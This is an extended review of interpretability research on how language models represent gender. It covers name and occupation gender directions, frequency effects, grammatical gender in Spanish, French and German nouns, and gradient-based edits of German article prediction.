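The last experiment used real biographies from 28 occupations, with names and pronouns removed. An and colleagues inserted each of the 470 names into 270 biographies per occupation and asked the model for the person's job, which took about 3.55 million prompts per model. Llama recognised dietitians more often when the name was feminine (a correlation of 0.68 with the share of women among people with that name) and pastors less often (−0.55). Names that scored as more feminine on the direction also led to a higher probability of "dietitian" (0.28) and a lower probability of "pastor" (−0.65).

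Across all 28 occupations, the two kinds of correlation agreed moderately in Llama (0.61) and closely in Phi (0.90), but they differed greatly for some occupations. For nurses, Llama's accuracy depended strongly on the name (0.66), but the direction showed little of this dependence (0.12). For professors, accuracy hardly depended on the name (0.04), although the direction indicated a sizeable effect (−0.50). An and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so it is unknown whether the direction contributed to the predictions or was only correlated with something else about the names.

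One of their examples is close to a conflict case, although they don't discuss it as one. A biography describes a nutrition coach who blogs about her pregnancy and new motherhood. With the name Bonnie, Llama correctly answered "dietitian", but with Duc or Hunter it answered "personal trainer". The text makes clear that the person is a mother, so a model that relied on gender as given by the whole text should not have changed its answer with the name. However, this is a single biography, and names differ in more than gender.

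### Why population shares cannot decide

People who write about a Margarete usually call her "she". The share of women among people named Margarete is therefore almost the same as the share of "she" among pronouns near the name, so a score that tracks one will also track the other.

Word counts alone can produce the agreement. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used GloVe embeddings, which come from counts of how often words occur near each other. For 50 names used by both men and women, a name's closeness to female words correlated at 0.84 with the share of people with that name who were women in the 1990 US census. For 50 occupations, the correlation with labour statistics was 0.90. Both correlations are higher than any that An and colleagues found for their directions, though the names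 and the measure were different.

For embeddings of this general kind, there is even a formula. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that if word2vec's embeddings reproduced the counts in their training text perfectly, and under a further assumption about their geometry, a word's position along the line from "he" to "she" would be

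position of w = C · log( p(w | she) / p(w | he) )

Here p(w | she) is the probability of finding w near "she", and C is a constant that depends on the pair. Under those conditions, the direction measures only how often a word occurs near the pronouns.

Real embeddings deviate systematically from the counts. In embeddings that Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, "queen" should have been 0.365 towards the female side and "nurse" 0.190, going by the counts, but they were at 0.826 and 1.047. Randomly chosen neutral words barely changed on average. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to shared neighbours, because "nurse" appears near other words that appear near "she". A gender direction can therefore go well beyond direct counts without reflecting meaning.

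### What would separate the two readings

A researcher would need the training text as well as the population records. For each name, let P be the share of women among the people who have it, and T the share of "she" among the pronouns that accompany it in the text. One could then fit

score = a + b·P + c·T

to names for which P and T differ, such as a name that mostly women have but whose few famous bearers are men. A large c with b near zero would mean that the scores follow the text.

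In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for occupations, using an earlier OLMo model, whose training text is public. They counted gendered words in sentences that mention 220 occupations. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones, far fewer than labour statistics would suggest. The base model's sentences followed the training text, but with slightly fewer women. The study measured only what the model wrote, and the model's activations could follow a different pattern.

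Even a clear result for T would leave the question about meaning open, because a text-only model would have learned either kind of direction from its text. Comparing pronouns with other evidence in the text, such as "actress" or "his sister", would be more informative. The two rarely conflict in natural writing, so a researcher would have to swap the pronouns for some female names, leave the descriptions unchanged, and train the model again. If those names still landed at the female end, the direction would not depend only on names and pronouns appearing together.

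The direction could still depend on less direct cues in the wording. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that the geometric patterns formed by word representations can survive large changes to the counts behind them, because many words contribute to each pattern. Removing every "she" near "Margarete" might change little if hundreds of other words near the name are also associated with women.

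Simple counts also do not always predict what a model does. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked the newer OLMo 3 to write stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. The share of women in the stories was higher than in the US workforce, except in the most male-dominated jobs. After the first round of fine-tuning (further training on example instructions and responses), the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model. Yet the fine-tuning text contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared in it mainly with men.

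### French without meaning

In *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, Conti and Wisniewski (2023) avoided the problem of counting by generating the training text themselves. They wrote a grammar whose rules have probabilities, so they could set how often a noun phrase got a gendered article, as in "une artiste" (a female artist), or a neutral determiner, as in "chaque artiste" (each artist), which leaves the gender open. To keep meaning out, they had the grammar combine 400 nouns with other French words into sentences that are grammatical but don't describe anything coherent.

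They trained small three-layer transformers on 10,000 such sentences, then trained a probe on the last layer to predict whether a noun was masculine or feminine. They tested the probe only on nouns it had not been trained on. Each word was a single token, so its spelling could not reveal its gender. They repeated every experiment with 20 models.

In the first experiment, some nouns always appeared with gendered articles or adjectives in the training text and others never did. The probe's accuracy was as follows.

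| Noun in the training text | Tested without a gender cue | Tested with a gender cue |
|---|---|---|
| Never with a gender cue | 50.4% | 95.8% |
| Always with a gender cue | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The 99.3% accuracy on unseen nouns shows that a nearly perfect gender probe does not require meaning. These models had no people to represent and no coherent descriptions to learn from, only agreement between words. A model trained on real French may get its gender direction differently, since real text also provides meaning.

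The second experiment added nouns that, like "artiste", can denote a person of either gender. In gendered phrases, one group of these nouns was feminine 25% of the time, another 50% and a third 75%. When a test sentence contained a gender cue, the probe almost always followed it, even against the noun's usual gender. Without a cue, the probe weakly favoured the noun's more frequent gender. It classified nouns that had been feminine 75% of the time as feminine in only 60.9% of cases.

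Conti and Wisniewski conclude that the models did not amplify the imbalance in their training text, whereas earlier work on natural language had reported amplification. The figure of 60.9% counts yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't mean that the models stored a frequency of 61%. If each activation cleanly encoded "feminine three times out of four", a probe that picks the likelier gender would answer "feminine" every time, giving 100%. The lower figure suggests a slight push towards feminine that other variation often outweighs.

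Accuracy also depended slightly on how often a noun occurred. Without a cue, it rose from 73.9% for the rarest quarter of nouns to 77.3% for the most common quarter.

The third experiment varied the balance of the whole text, from equal numbers of masculine and feminine noun phrases to only 10% feminine. Conti and Wisniewski tested nouns whose gender the text had never revealed, and measured

bias = 2 × (share of predictions for the majority gender) − 1

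which is 0 for an even split and 1 if the probe always picks the majority gender. One would expect the bias to grow as feminine phrases became rarer, and it did not. Models trained on the same mixture varied widely, some favouring the majority gender and others the minority, and even balanced text produced lopsided models. Some of this may come from the probe, which has no label for a noun of unknown gender.

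So the probe followed frequency loosely for individual nouns and hardly at all for the text as a whole. It is uncertain how much of this holds for large models. Conti and Wisniewski tried a larger transformer and the probe's accuracy didn't change much, but that model was still tiny by current standards.

### Co-occurrence counts and linear representations

Frequency may also affect whether a model represents something linearly at all. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied this for facts such as which instrument a musician plays. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", its layers turn the activation of "Miles Davis" (s) into one that produces "trumpet" (o). Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear formula,

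o ≈ W·s + b

could stand in for those layers for every musician. They estimated W and b from eight examples, then used them to edit the activation of "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar" instead. The share of edits that succeed is the causality score.

Across 24 factual relations, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms occurred together in the training text. It correlated less with the frequency of either term alone (0.66 and 0.59). Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, how early in training the pairs reached these counts made no difference.

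The link between frequency and linearity is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use measurements of linearity to estimate how often a term like "The Beatles" had occurred in the training text. Their estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. But a model can answer correctly without representing the fact linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star in 84% of cases, although stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average and the causality score was just 44%.

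Merullo and colleagues left gender out because it is unclear what to count. They note that models associate "pilot" with men, but "pilot" does not lead to the word "man" as "France" leads to "Paris". The method does work on gender, however. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which introduced it, reports causality scores of 0.94 for the gender of names and 1.00 for the gender of occupations, against 0.31 for the chief executives of companies. Gender has an advantage because there are only two possible answers. For names, the formula worked best on the embedding, before any layer had added context, so it captured a property of the name rather than of a particular person in a sentence.

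The thresholds are harder to transfer because the ratio of "she" to "he" distinguishes "Margarete" from "Jody", and Merullo and colleagues did not study ratios. Gender and facts are also formalized differently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how theorists define a concept like gender as one direction, using word pairs that differ only in that concept, whereas the formula for facts is a map from one activation to another.

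A gender direction could depend on frequency and still be more than a convention of text, since a model also has to read about a fact often enough to learn it. The work does suggest that rare names should fit a gender direction worse than common names with the same share of women. Researchers could check this with the 470 names of An and colleagues, since OLMo-7B was one of the models they used and anyone can search its training text.

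## Spanish and French nouns: separating grammatical gender from meaning

Every noun in Spanish and French has a grammatical gender, including thousands of nouns for things that have no sex. Unlike the English word pairs, these nouns can differ in the surface cue without differing in meaning about sex. In the two-number example, where the first number represents meaning and the second the surface cue, "hermana" (sister) is at (1, 1) and "hermano" (brother) is at (−1, −1), so a direction fitted to such pairs mixes the two. But "mesa" (table) is at (0, 1) and "libro" (book) is at (0, −1), so they differ only in agreement, along (0, 1). A researcher could fit a direction to nouns like "mesa" and "libro", remove it from words for people, and see how much of the difference between "actor" and "actriz" (actress) remains.

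The plan works only if feminine nouns for things differ from masculine ones in agreement and nothing else.

### Inanimate nouns in word embeddings

The first experiments used word embeddings. In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) took 529 pairs of inanimate nouns in Italian and German and compared the average similarity of pairs that share a gender with that of pairs that don't. They repeated the comparison on the English translations, which have no grammatical gender.

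| Embeddings | Same gender | Different gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English translations of the Italian pairs | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English translations of the German pairs | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

In English, "journey" is one of the ten nearest neighbours of "trip". In Italian, most of the ten nearest neighbours of the feminine "gita" (trip) are also feminine, and the masculine "viaggio" (journey) is not among the ten.

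Gonen and colleagues suspected that agreement caused the gap, since the feminine "gita" occurs with "lunga" (long) and the masculine "viaggio" with "lungo". They retrained the embeddings after changing the words around each noun, putting them all into the feminine for Italian and reducing them to their dictionary forms for German. The gap shrank to 0.013 in Italian and 0.043 in German, removing 92% and 100% of the excess over English. Nearly all of the effect came from the forms of neighbouring words.

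Removing the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues from the embeddings after training reduced the Italian gap much less, from 0.057 to 0.049. Directions based on words for men and women also capture the grammatical gender of nouns for objects. On the line between "lui" (he) and "lei" (she), the feminine noun "zuppa" (soup) was at −0.079, close to the −0.10 for "nurse" on the corresponding English line.

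Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, responded by computing two directions for Spanish and French. For the semantic direction they used pairs like "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man). For the grammatical direction they used about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for the line that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each. It predicted grammatical gender with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.389, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean unrelated ones. Zhou and colleagues then subtracted the overlap:

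d_s = d_pairs − (d_pairs · d_g) d_g

d_pairs is the direction from the word pairs, d_g is the grammatical direction, and d_s is the cleaned semantic direction. In a plot of selected Spanish words, most objects were near zero on d_s, while the masculine and feminine forms of occupations were on opposite sides.

The feminine forms were further from zero than the masculine ones. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a bias, but it could partly reflect correct usage, because Spanish also uses masculine forms for people in general. A more serious problem is that the nouns they used for the grammatical direction included words like "mujer" (woman), so that direction may also contain some meaning.

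### Twelve thousand nouns in contextual models

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, applied the idea to activations. They had a language model suggest common inanimate nouns, then removed words for people, animals and occupations by hand. This left 5,988 Spanish nouns and 5,998 French ones, balanced between masculine and feminine.

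They put each noun into ten short, neutral template sentences about mentioning, observing or describing the thing, and also collected Wikipedia sentences containing it. They recorded the noun's activation in the last layer of four models: BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and the multilingual mBERT and XLM-R for both. All four are encoders, which read a whole sentence at once and learn by filling in missing words.

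From these activations Xiao and Li computed a grammatical direction in three ways: the difference of means, LDA, and a linear classifier that seeks the widest gap between the classes. They removed the direction from the activations of other nouns and of 100 pairs of occupation words, such as "profesor" and "profesora", which they had kept out of the fitting. Three scores describe the result:

noun reduction R = 1 − (noun gap after) / (noun gap before)

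occupation preservation P = (occupation gap after) / (occupation gap before)

trade-off T = 2RP / (R + P)

Each gap is the distance between masculine and feminine words along a semantic direction derived from words associated with men and with women. (Some of the paper's formulas measure the gaps along the removed direction instead, but removal would make all of those gaps zero, which doesn't fit the reported numbers.) A high R means that words for objects no longer differ by gender, and a high P means that words for occupations still do.

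The difference of means had an average trade-off of 0.870 across all settings, compared with 0.771 for the classifier and 0.578 for LDA.

| Model | R, templates | P, templates | T, templates | T, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETO, Spanish | 0.980 | 0.921 | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| mBERT, Spanish | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| XLM-R, Spanish | 0.957 | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.901 |
| CamemBERT, French | 0.989 | 0.784 | 0.875 | 0.837 |
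| mBERT, French | 0.968 | 0.767 | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| XLM-R, French | 0.980 | 0.759 | 0.855 | 0.860 |

Xiao and Li conclude that templates give the purest grammatical direction and work better than natural text. Templates had the higher noun reduction in all six cases, but Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six on the trade-off, the paper's main measure.

They also tried giving less weight to nouns that lean towards words for men or women, reasoning that ordinary text may give some objects gendered associations. For example, they say Spanish writers link the moon (feminine "luna") with softness and the sun (masculine "sol") with strength. In BETO, this weighting lowered the noun reduction from 0.980 to about 0.92 and barely changed the preservation score. In XLM-R, it made almost no difference to either.

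### How much the scores prove

The high noun reduction follows almost entirely from the method. Let δ be the average masculine noun minus the average feminine noun, and s the semantic direction. If the gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores, it starts at |s · δ|. After the removal of a direction d of length 1, it is

|s · δ − (s · d)(d · δ)|

With the difference of means, d points the same way as δ, so the two terms are equal and the gap is zero. The noun reduction is 1 on the nouns used for fitting, and close to 1 on other nouns as long as the two sets have similar averages. It would be just as high if feminine nouns differed from masculine ones mainly in topic. LDA and the classifier score lower because their directions deviate from δ, and the weighting lowers the score for the same reason. The ranking of the methods is therefore weak evidence of which isolates grammatical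 gender best.

The preservation score is more informative. Removing the line along which objects differ left between 76% and 92% of the occupation gap. If occupations differed along that same line, the gap would have closed. Most of what separates "actriz" from "actor" along the semantic direction therefore does not separate "mesa" from "libro".

The part that survives the removal of agreement could reflect patterns in text rather than meaning. "Actriz" (actress) has a different ending from "actor", and it also appears in texts with "ella" (she) and women's first names, which the feminine noun "mesa" (table) rarely does. A direction for any of these patterns would remain after agreement was removed.

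### The article next to the noun

The templates keep the topic constant but change the article or other determiner to match the noun's gender, so "mesa" appears with "la" and "libro" with "el". Averaging over thousands of nouns cancels out what is peculiar to each noun but keeps this difference in articles. Attention can carry information from the article into the noun's activation, so the direction could reflect "la" and "el" in the sentence even if the model had stored nothing about the noun's gender. Testing on held-out nouns would not reveal this, because they come with articles too.

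Conti and Wisniewski showed with artificial French that models can use such cues. Articles also matter when a model learns its embeddings. In *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, Veeman and Basirat (2020) deleted the articles from Swedish Wikipedia before training and found that a gender classifier's accuracy dropped to 85.61%. They concluded that articles supply much of the information about gender, though evidently not all of it. In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetci (2020) likewise attribute the effects of grammatical gender to function words such as articles.

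Some evidence conflicts with this. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) rewrote Spanish sentences, changing the gender of a noun for a person and of every word that agrees with it, as from "el programador talentoso" to "la programadora talentosa" (the talented programmer). They then measured the average change in mBERT's activations for each type of word. The change for nouns had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the change for adjectives but only 0.58 with the change for determiners, such as "el" and "la". A noun's activation therefore does more than copy the determiner's representation of gender, although it could still record the determiner in another form.

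A gendered word nearby does not always have much effect. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch model in *Is She Even Relevant?* and found that the word for "plumber" often stayed on the male side of a gender direction, even in "Zij is een loodgieter" (she is a plumber). But a pronoun at the start of the sentence is a different cue from an article that must agree with the noun.

Xiao and Li report no test that would separate the article from the noun, but several are possible in Spanish and French. Spanish "cada" (each) has a single form, so a direction that still separated "cada mesa" from "cada libro" could not depend on the determiner. "Agua" (water) is feminine but takes "el" in the singular, so a direction that tracked the article would place it with the masculine nouns. French "l'" is the same for both genders, as in "l'école" (the school, feminine) and "l'arbre" (the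 tree, masculine). A separate test for reliance on spelling could use words like "mano" (hand), a feminine noun ending in "-o", and "mapa" (map), a masculine one ending in "-a".

If the direction passed all of these tests, it would show that the model knows the noun's gender without being given it in the sentence. For a table, however, that gender is itself a convention of wording, one that the model had learned for the noun. (German articles, which change with case as well as gender, allow a closer look at whether models learn a rule or individual word forms.)

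### Other layers and other models

Xiao and Li used only the last layer of each encoder, which is probably not the best layer for finding gender information. In *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Schröter and Basirat (2025) found that information about grammatical gender in mBERT increased through the layers, peaked between the ninth and eleventh of twelve, and declined slightly in the last. They also found that classifiers trained on Arabic transferred best to Italian, which has the same two genders, while those trained on Danish, which divides nouns into common and neuter, transferred poorly to other languages.

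Schröter and Basirat interpret the pattern as evidence that gender depends on abstract features of meaning, because later layers are usually more semantic. But the nouns in this experiment came from ordinary annotated sentences, so the later layers could also contain more information from nearby articles and adjectives. A multilingual model could use one representation of "takes feminine agreement" for both Arabic and Italian.

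Models that generate text from left to right also have shared directions for grammatical gender, as encoders do. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) identifies features for gender, number and tense in two such models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Many of these features work across languages, and deleting only the multilingual ones reduced classifiers' performance to near chance. Testing these models on Spanish or French would not remove the problem with articles, because the model processes the article before it reaches the noun.

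### Is grammatical gender free of meaning?

So far "mesa" has had a 0 for meaning. Linguists have long disagreed about whether the gender of nouns for objects is arbitrary. Gender clearly corresponds to meaning in nouns for people, which form the "semantic core" of a gender system. In *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems*, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked whether any inanimate nouns belong to it too.

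To measure meaning without the influence of gendered articles, they used the embeddings of each noun's translation in five languages without grammatical gender: English, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Turkish. For each of 18 gendered languages, they found the combination of embedding values that best correlated with the nouns' genders, then checked the correlation on nouns they had set aside. The correlation was statistically significant for 55 of the 90 language pairs after a strict correction for the number of tests.

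Williams and colleagues found no significant correlation for Slovak, Croatian or Ukrainian with any of the five measures, and found one for Slovenian only with Mandarin. They suspect that they had too few nouns in these cases. Croatian had fewer than 500, compared with several thousand for Spanish and French. The abstract nevertheless reports a significant correlation in 18 languages, which is the number they tested.

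The English figures of Gonen and colleagues also suggest that part of the German gap reflects what the nouns mean. Noun pairs that share a German gender were 0.043 more similar in English embeddings than pairs that don't, even though English text contains no German articles.

Grammatical gender can correlate with aspects of meaning other than sex. In Greek, for example, words for fruits and vegetables are often neuter. If many words for food had one gender and many words for tools another, the method would find a significant correlation unrelated to sex. Similarly, the average feminine noun may differ from the average masculine noun in topic, and a probe based on the difference of means would include that difference.

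### Adjectives and the meaning of the noun

Boroditsky and Schmidt reported in 2000 that German speakers, whose word for "bridge" is feminine ("Brücke"), described bridges with stereotypically feminine adjectives, while Spanish speakers, whose word is masculine ("puente"), used stereotypically masculine ones. Later attempts to replicate the result have failed. If people did write this way, a model could learn from text to associate grammatically feminine objects with women, and a probe trained on objects would partly reflect the stereotype.

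Large text collections do show a link between a noun's gender and the adjectives used with it, as *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) reports. But a noun's meaning could influence both, so the link might exist even if gender had no effect on anyone's choice of adjective. Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, tried to separate the two in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They collected pairs of inanimate nouns and adjectives from Wikipedia and reduced the adjectives to their dictionary forms, so that endings could not reveal the gender. They then trained a model to predict the adjective from the noun's gender g and its meaning n, and estimated which adjectives people would use if nouns of every meaning had gender g:

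p(a | do(g)) = Σₙ p(a | g, n) p(n)

The "do" marks an imagined intervention on a noun's gender. The formula compares adjectives across the same range of meanings under each gender, whereas ordinary statistics compare the adjectives used with feminine and masculine nouns, which can also differ in meaning.

Before controlling for meaning, knowing a noun's gender reduced the uncertainty about its adjective by 0.24 to 0.55 bits, depending on the language and the measure of meaning. Adding the control brought the reduction below 0.001 bits in every case, and for Spanish it fell from 0.238 to 0.00005 bits. The remaining effect differed statistically from that of random gender labels but was far too small to matter in practice.

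The result depends on how well the measure of meaning works. Stanczak and colleagues used embeddings trained on text without adjectives, which could still contain some gender information from pronouns or verbs. If they did, the control would remove part of the effect it was meant to isolate. However, a second measure, based on a database of relations between word meanings called WordNet, does not use running text and gave even smaller effects. Both measures agree only loosely with human judgements of similarity, and the nouns were all fairly common. Gender might still matter for particular groups of nouns, such as artefacts.

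Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, also found evidence against the bridge effect in nine languages. However, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, had language models describe nouns with adjectives and could predict the nouns' gender from those adjectives better than chance. This result is compatible with the causal study because adjectives also reveal what kind of thing a noun refers to, and kinds of things are unevenly distributed across the genders.

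The words for "moon" and "sun" may therefore be poor guides to the rest of the vocabulary. Topic is more likely to contaminate a direction fitted to nouns for objects, and templates only partly prevent this. They replace the words around the noun, but the noun's own meaning still affects the activation.

### From tables to women

A probe trained on "mesa" (table) and "libro" (book) will probably classify "hermana" (sister) as feminine, but this does not show whether the model represents sisters as female. "Hermana" takes the same articles as "mesa", so a direction that encodes only grammatical agreement would produce the same classification.

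When a noun refers to a person, researchers can change its gender and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Amini and colleagues did this by replacing "la mujer" (the woman) with "el hombre" (the man) in sentences such as "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" (the woman gave birth to 6 babies). Probes that had predicted gender from whole-sentence activations with over 90% accuracy were only about 60% accurate on data that included such rewritten sentences. Much of their earlier accuracy had come from other content that tends to accompany each gender. The same experiment is impossible with "mesa" (table), because it has no masculine form and replacing it with another noun would change the meaning as well as the gender.

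After the object direction is removed, any remaining difference between words for women and words for men needs an explanation other than the agreement they share with objects. The best words for testing this difference are nouns that have one fixed grammatical gender but can refer to anyone, such as the feminine "víctima" (victim) and the masculine "personaje" (character). In a sentence about a male victim, the score on the object direction should stay feminine, while the score on a direction for the person's gender should move to the male side.

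Xiao and Li's 100 occupation pairs cannot provide this test, because the feminine form in every pair refers to a woman. Grammatical gender and ideas about people are also hard to separate in practice. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) reports that grammatically masculine words in a prompt generally lead image generators to depict more men.

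## German articles: a gender rule or memorised word forms

In Spanish, the article almost always matches the noun's gender, so Xiao and Li's direction could have reflected either one. German makes it easier to tell the two apart. Its articles depend on case (the noun's role in the sentence) as well as gender, and different genders share some of the same forms. These are the definite articles for singular nouns:

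| | Nominative (subject) | Accusative (direct object) | Dative (indirect object) | Genitive (possessor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The article "der" goes with a masculine noun in "der Löffel ist neu" (the spoon is new) but with a feminine one in "mit der Gabel" (with the fork), because "mit" requires the dative. A direction that tracked only the article would group "Gabel" in this phrase with the masculine nouns, while one that tracked gender would group it with the feminine ones. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, left German out of an intervention on translation models because of this ambiguity.

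The German word for "fork" is grammatically feminine although forks have no sex, so this test concerns agreement and not meaning. But a model that has only memorised which articles go with which wordings may have no separate representation of a German noun's gender for a probe to find.

### What a rule and memorised forms predict

*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) compares two hypotheses about how models choose a German article. The model may have memorised associations between articles and particular contexts, or it may work out the noun's gender and case and choose the article from those. Correct output is consistent with both hypotheses. For example, *GRUFF* (2026) reports that models almost always choose a pronoun that agrees with a masculine or feminine German noun, even with no earlier sentence to copy from, but they could do this by memorisation or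 by working out the noun's gender.

Drechsel and colleagues therefore edited models to favour the wrong article for one combination of gender and case, and measured the effect on the others. If the edit favours "die" over "der" for masculine subjects, there are three possible outcomes, shown in the table.

| Phrase | Correct article | Local rule | General rule | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… Löffel" as subject | der | more "die" | more "die" | more "die" |
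| "mit … Löffel" | dem | no change | more "der" | no change |
| "mit … Gabel" | der | no change | no change | more "die" |

Under a local rule, the edit would affect only the trained cell. Under a general rule, the edited model would treat masculine nouns as feminine everywhere, so "der" would become more likely in the dative. Spillover would make phrases like "mit die Gabel" more likely, even though "die" is wrong there for a noun of any gender. Drechsel and colleagues take the first two patterns as signs of a rule and spillover as a sign of memorised forms.

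### From a swapped article to an edited model

Drechsel and Herbold (2025) developed the method, GRADIEND, for social biases such as those in English pronouns. It starts from a sentence with the article hidden, such as "… Löffel ist neu", where the real article is "der" and the swapped one is "die".

For each of the two, the researchers compute a gradient. This is a list with one number for every weight in the model, giving how much the error in predicting that article would change if the weight rose slightly. They then subtract one gradient from the other:

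∇Δ = ∇(real) − ∇(swapped)

Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels whatever they have in common. Adding a small multiple of the difference to the model's weights makes "die" more likely and "der" less likely.

The next step compresses the gradients. A small network turns the gradient for the swapped article into a single number h between −1 and 1, and then reconstructs the difference from that number:

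h = tanh(w₁ · ∇(swapped) + b₁)

∇Δ ≈ h w₂ + b₂

In feminine sentences the swap is from "die" to "der" instead, so h should be near 1 for one kind of sentence and near −1 for the other. For the ten remaining cells, the researchers set the "swapped" article equal to the real one, so the difference is zero and the network learns to output no change. The network takes the swapped article's gradient as input because models usually give the real article nearly all the probability, which makes the real article's gradient close to zero.

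Finally, the researchers edit the model's weights W:

W′ = W + α(h w₂ + b₂)

They set h to 1 or −1 to choose the direction of the swap. They chose the strength α that had the largest effect on the target article while preserving at least 99% of the model's performance on neutral sentences, which contained no articles or third-person pronouns.

### Effects in six models

Drechsel and colleagues used German Wikipedia to build a set of sentences for each of the twelve cells. The sets range from 16,075 sentences for the neuter dative to 61,328 for the feminine nominative. They used an automatic parser to label gender and case because, as GRADIEND's *Tutorial* points out, a search for "der" would have mixed several roles, including the genitive plural. When they checked 240 sentences by hand, 83% of the labels were right. The parser often confused masculine and neuter "des".

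They tested four encoders (GermanBERT, GBERT, ModernGBERT and EuroBERT) and two models that generate text from left to right (GermanGPT-2 and a Llama model). The models range from 109 million to 3.2 billion weights. The next table gives the average rise in the probability of "die", in percentage points, after an edit trained only on masculine and feminine subjects. "Der" is the correct article in all three columns.

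| Model | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GBERT | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ModernGBERT | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 |
| EuroBERT | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

All of these increases are statistically significant, even those that round to zero. The edit therefore spread to feminine nouns in other cases, as spillover predicts, but to very different degrees. The effect on the feminine dative was about two thirds of the effect on the trained cell in ModernGBERT, and about a fifteenth in EuroBERT.

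The effects across all twelve cells partly matched the general rule. The clearest exceptions were again the feminine dative and genitive, where the probability of "der" changed as spillover predicts in every model except Llama.

Drechsel and colleagues also listed the 1,000 weights that each edit changed most. Edits that swapped the same two articles in different cells shared many of these weights. Averaged over the models, the highest overlap between two such edits was between 75% and 90%, depending on the pair of articles. For a control group of four edits among cells with four different articles, the highest overlap was 38.9%. The researchers concluded that models at least partly rely on memorised associations.

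### A late step that produces "der"

Spillover can also occur in a model that follows the rule perfectly. Suppose a model works out gender and case, looks up the right article and gives it a score M points above all the others. When the scores are converted into probabilities, each wrong article gets a probability of about e^(−M). Now suppose an edit leaves the model's representation of gender intact and changes only this last step, adding ε to the score of "die" and subtracting ε from the score of "der". This produces spillover, because the probability of "die" rises by a factor of about e^(2ε) wherever "der" is correct, whether the noun is a masculine subject or a feminine noun after "mit".

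GRADIEND's training does little to prevent such an edit. The ten cells marked "no change" are used to train the small network to output zero when it receives their gradients. This does not penalise an edit that changes the model's behaviour in those cells. Their gradients are also mostly close to zero, so the network can learn to do this without distinguishing gender or case.

The shared weights are equally consistent with a late step. In the original method, Drechsel and Herbold excluded the final prediction layers but included the embeddings and every transformer layer, which leaves many weights close to the output. BERT-type models usually also use the embeddings to score output words. The German study refers only to "selected" weights and does not break down the overlap by layer. Finding the shared weights mostly in the last layers would support the late-step explanation.

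The control group provides better evidence for word-specific weights. Two of its edits both change feminine to neuter, one in the accusative ("die" to "das") and the other in the dative ("der" to "dem"). If the most affected weights represented gender, these two edits should share many of them. But in GermanBERT, no two control edits shared more than 27.4% of their most affected weights. The weights that GRADIEND changes most therefore seem to depend heavily on which articles are swapped, though a gender variable could still exist in weights that it changes less.

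One result suggests that such a variable exists. The reverse edit, from "die" to "der" for subjects, raised the probability of "des" with masculine nouns in the genitive. An edit that merely favoured "der" at the output should have lowered it, if anything. "Des" also became more likely with neuter nouns, which Drechsel and colleagues count as another kind of spillover. But masculine and neuter nouns take the same articles in the dative and genitive, so a model that distinguished feminine nouns from all others would also show this effect.

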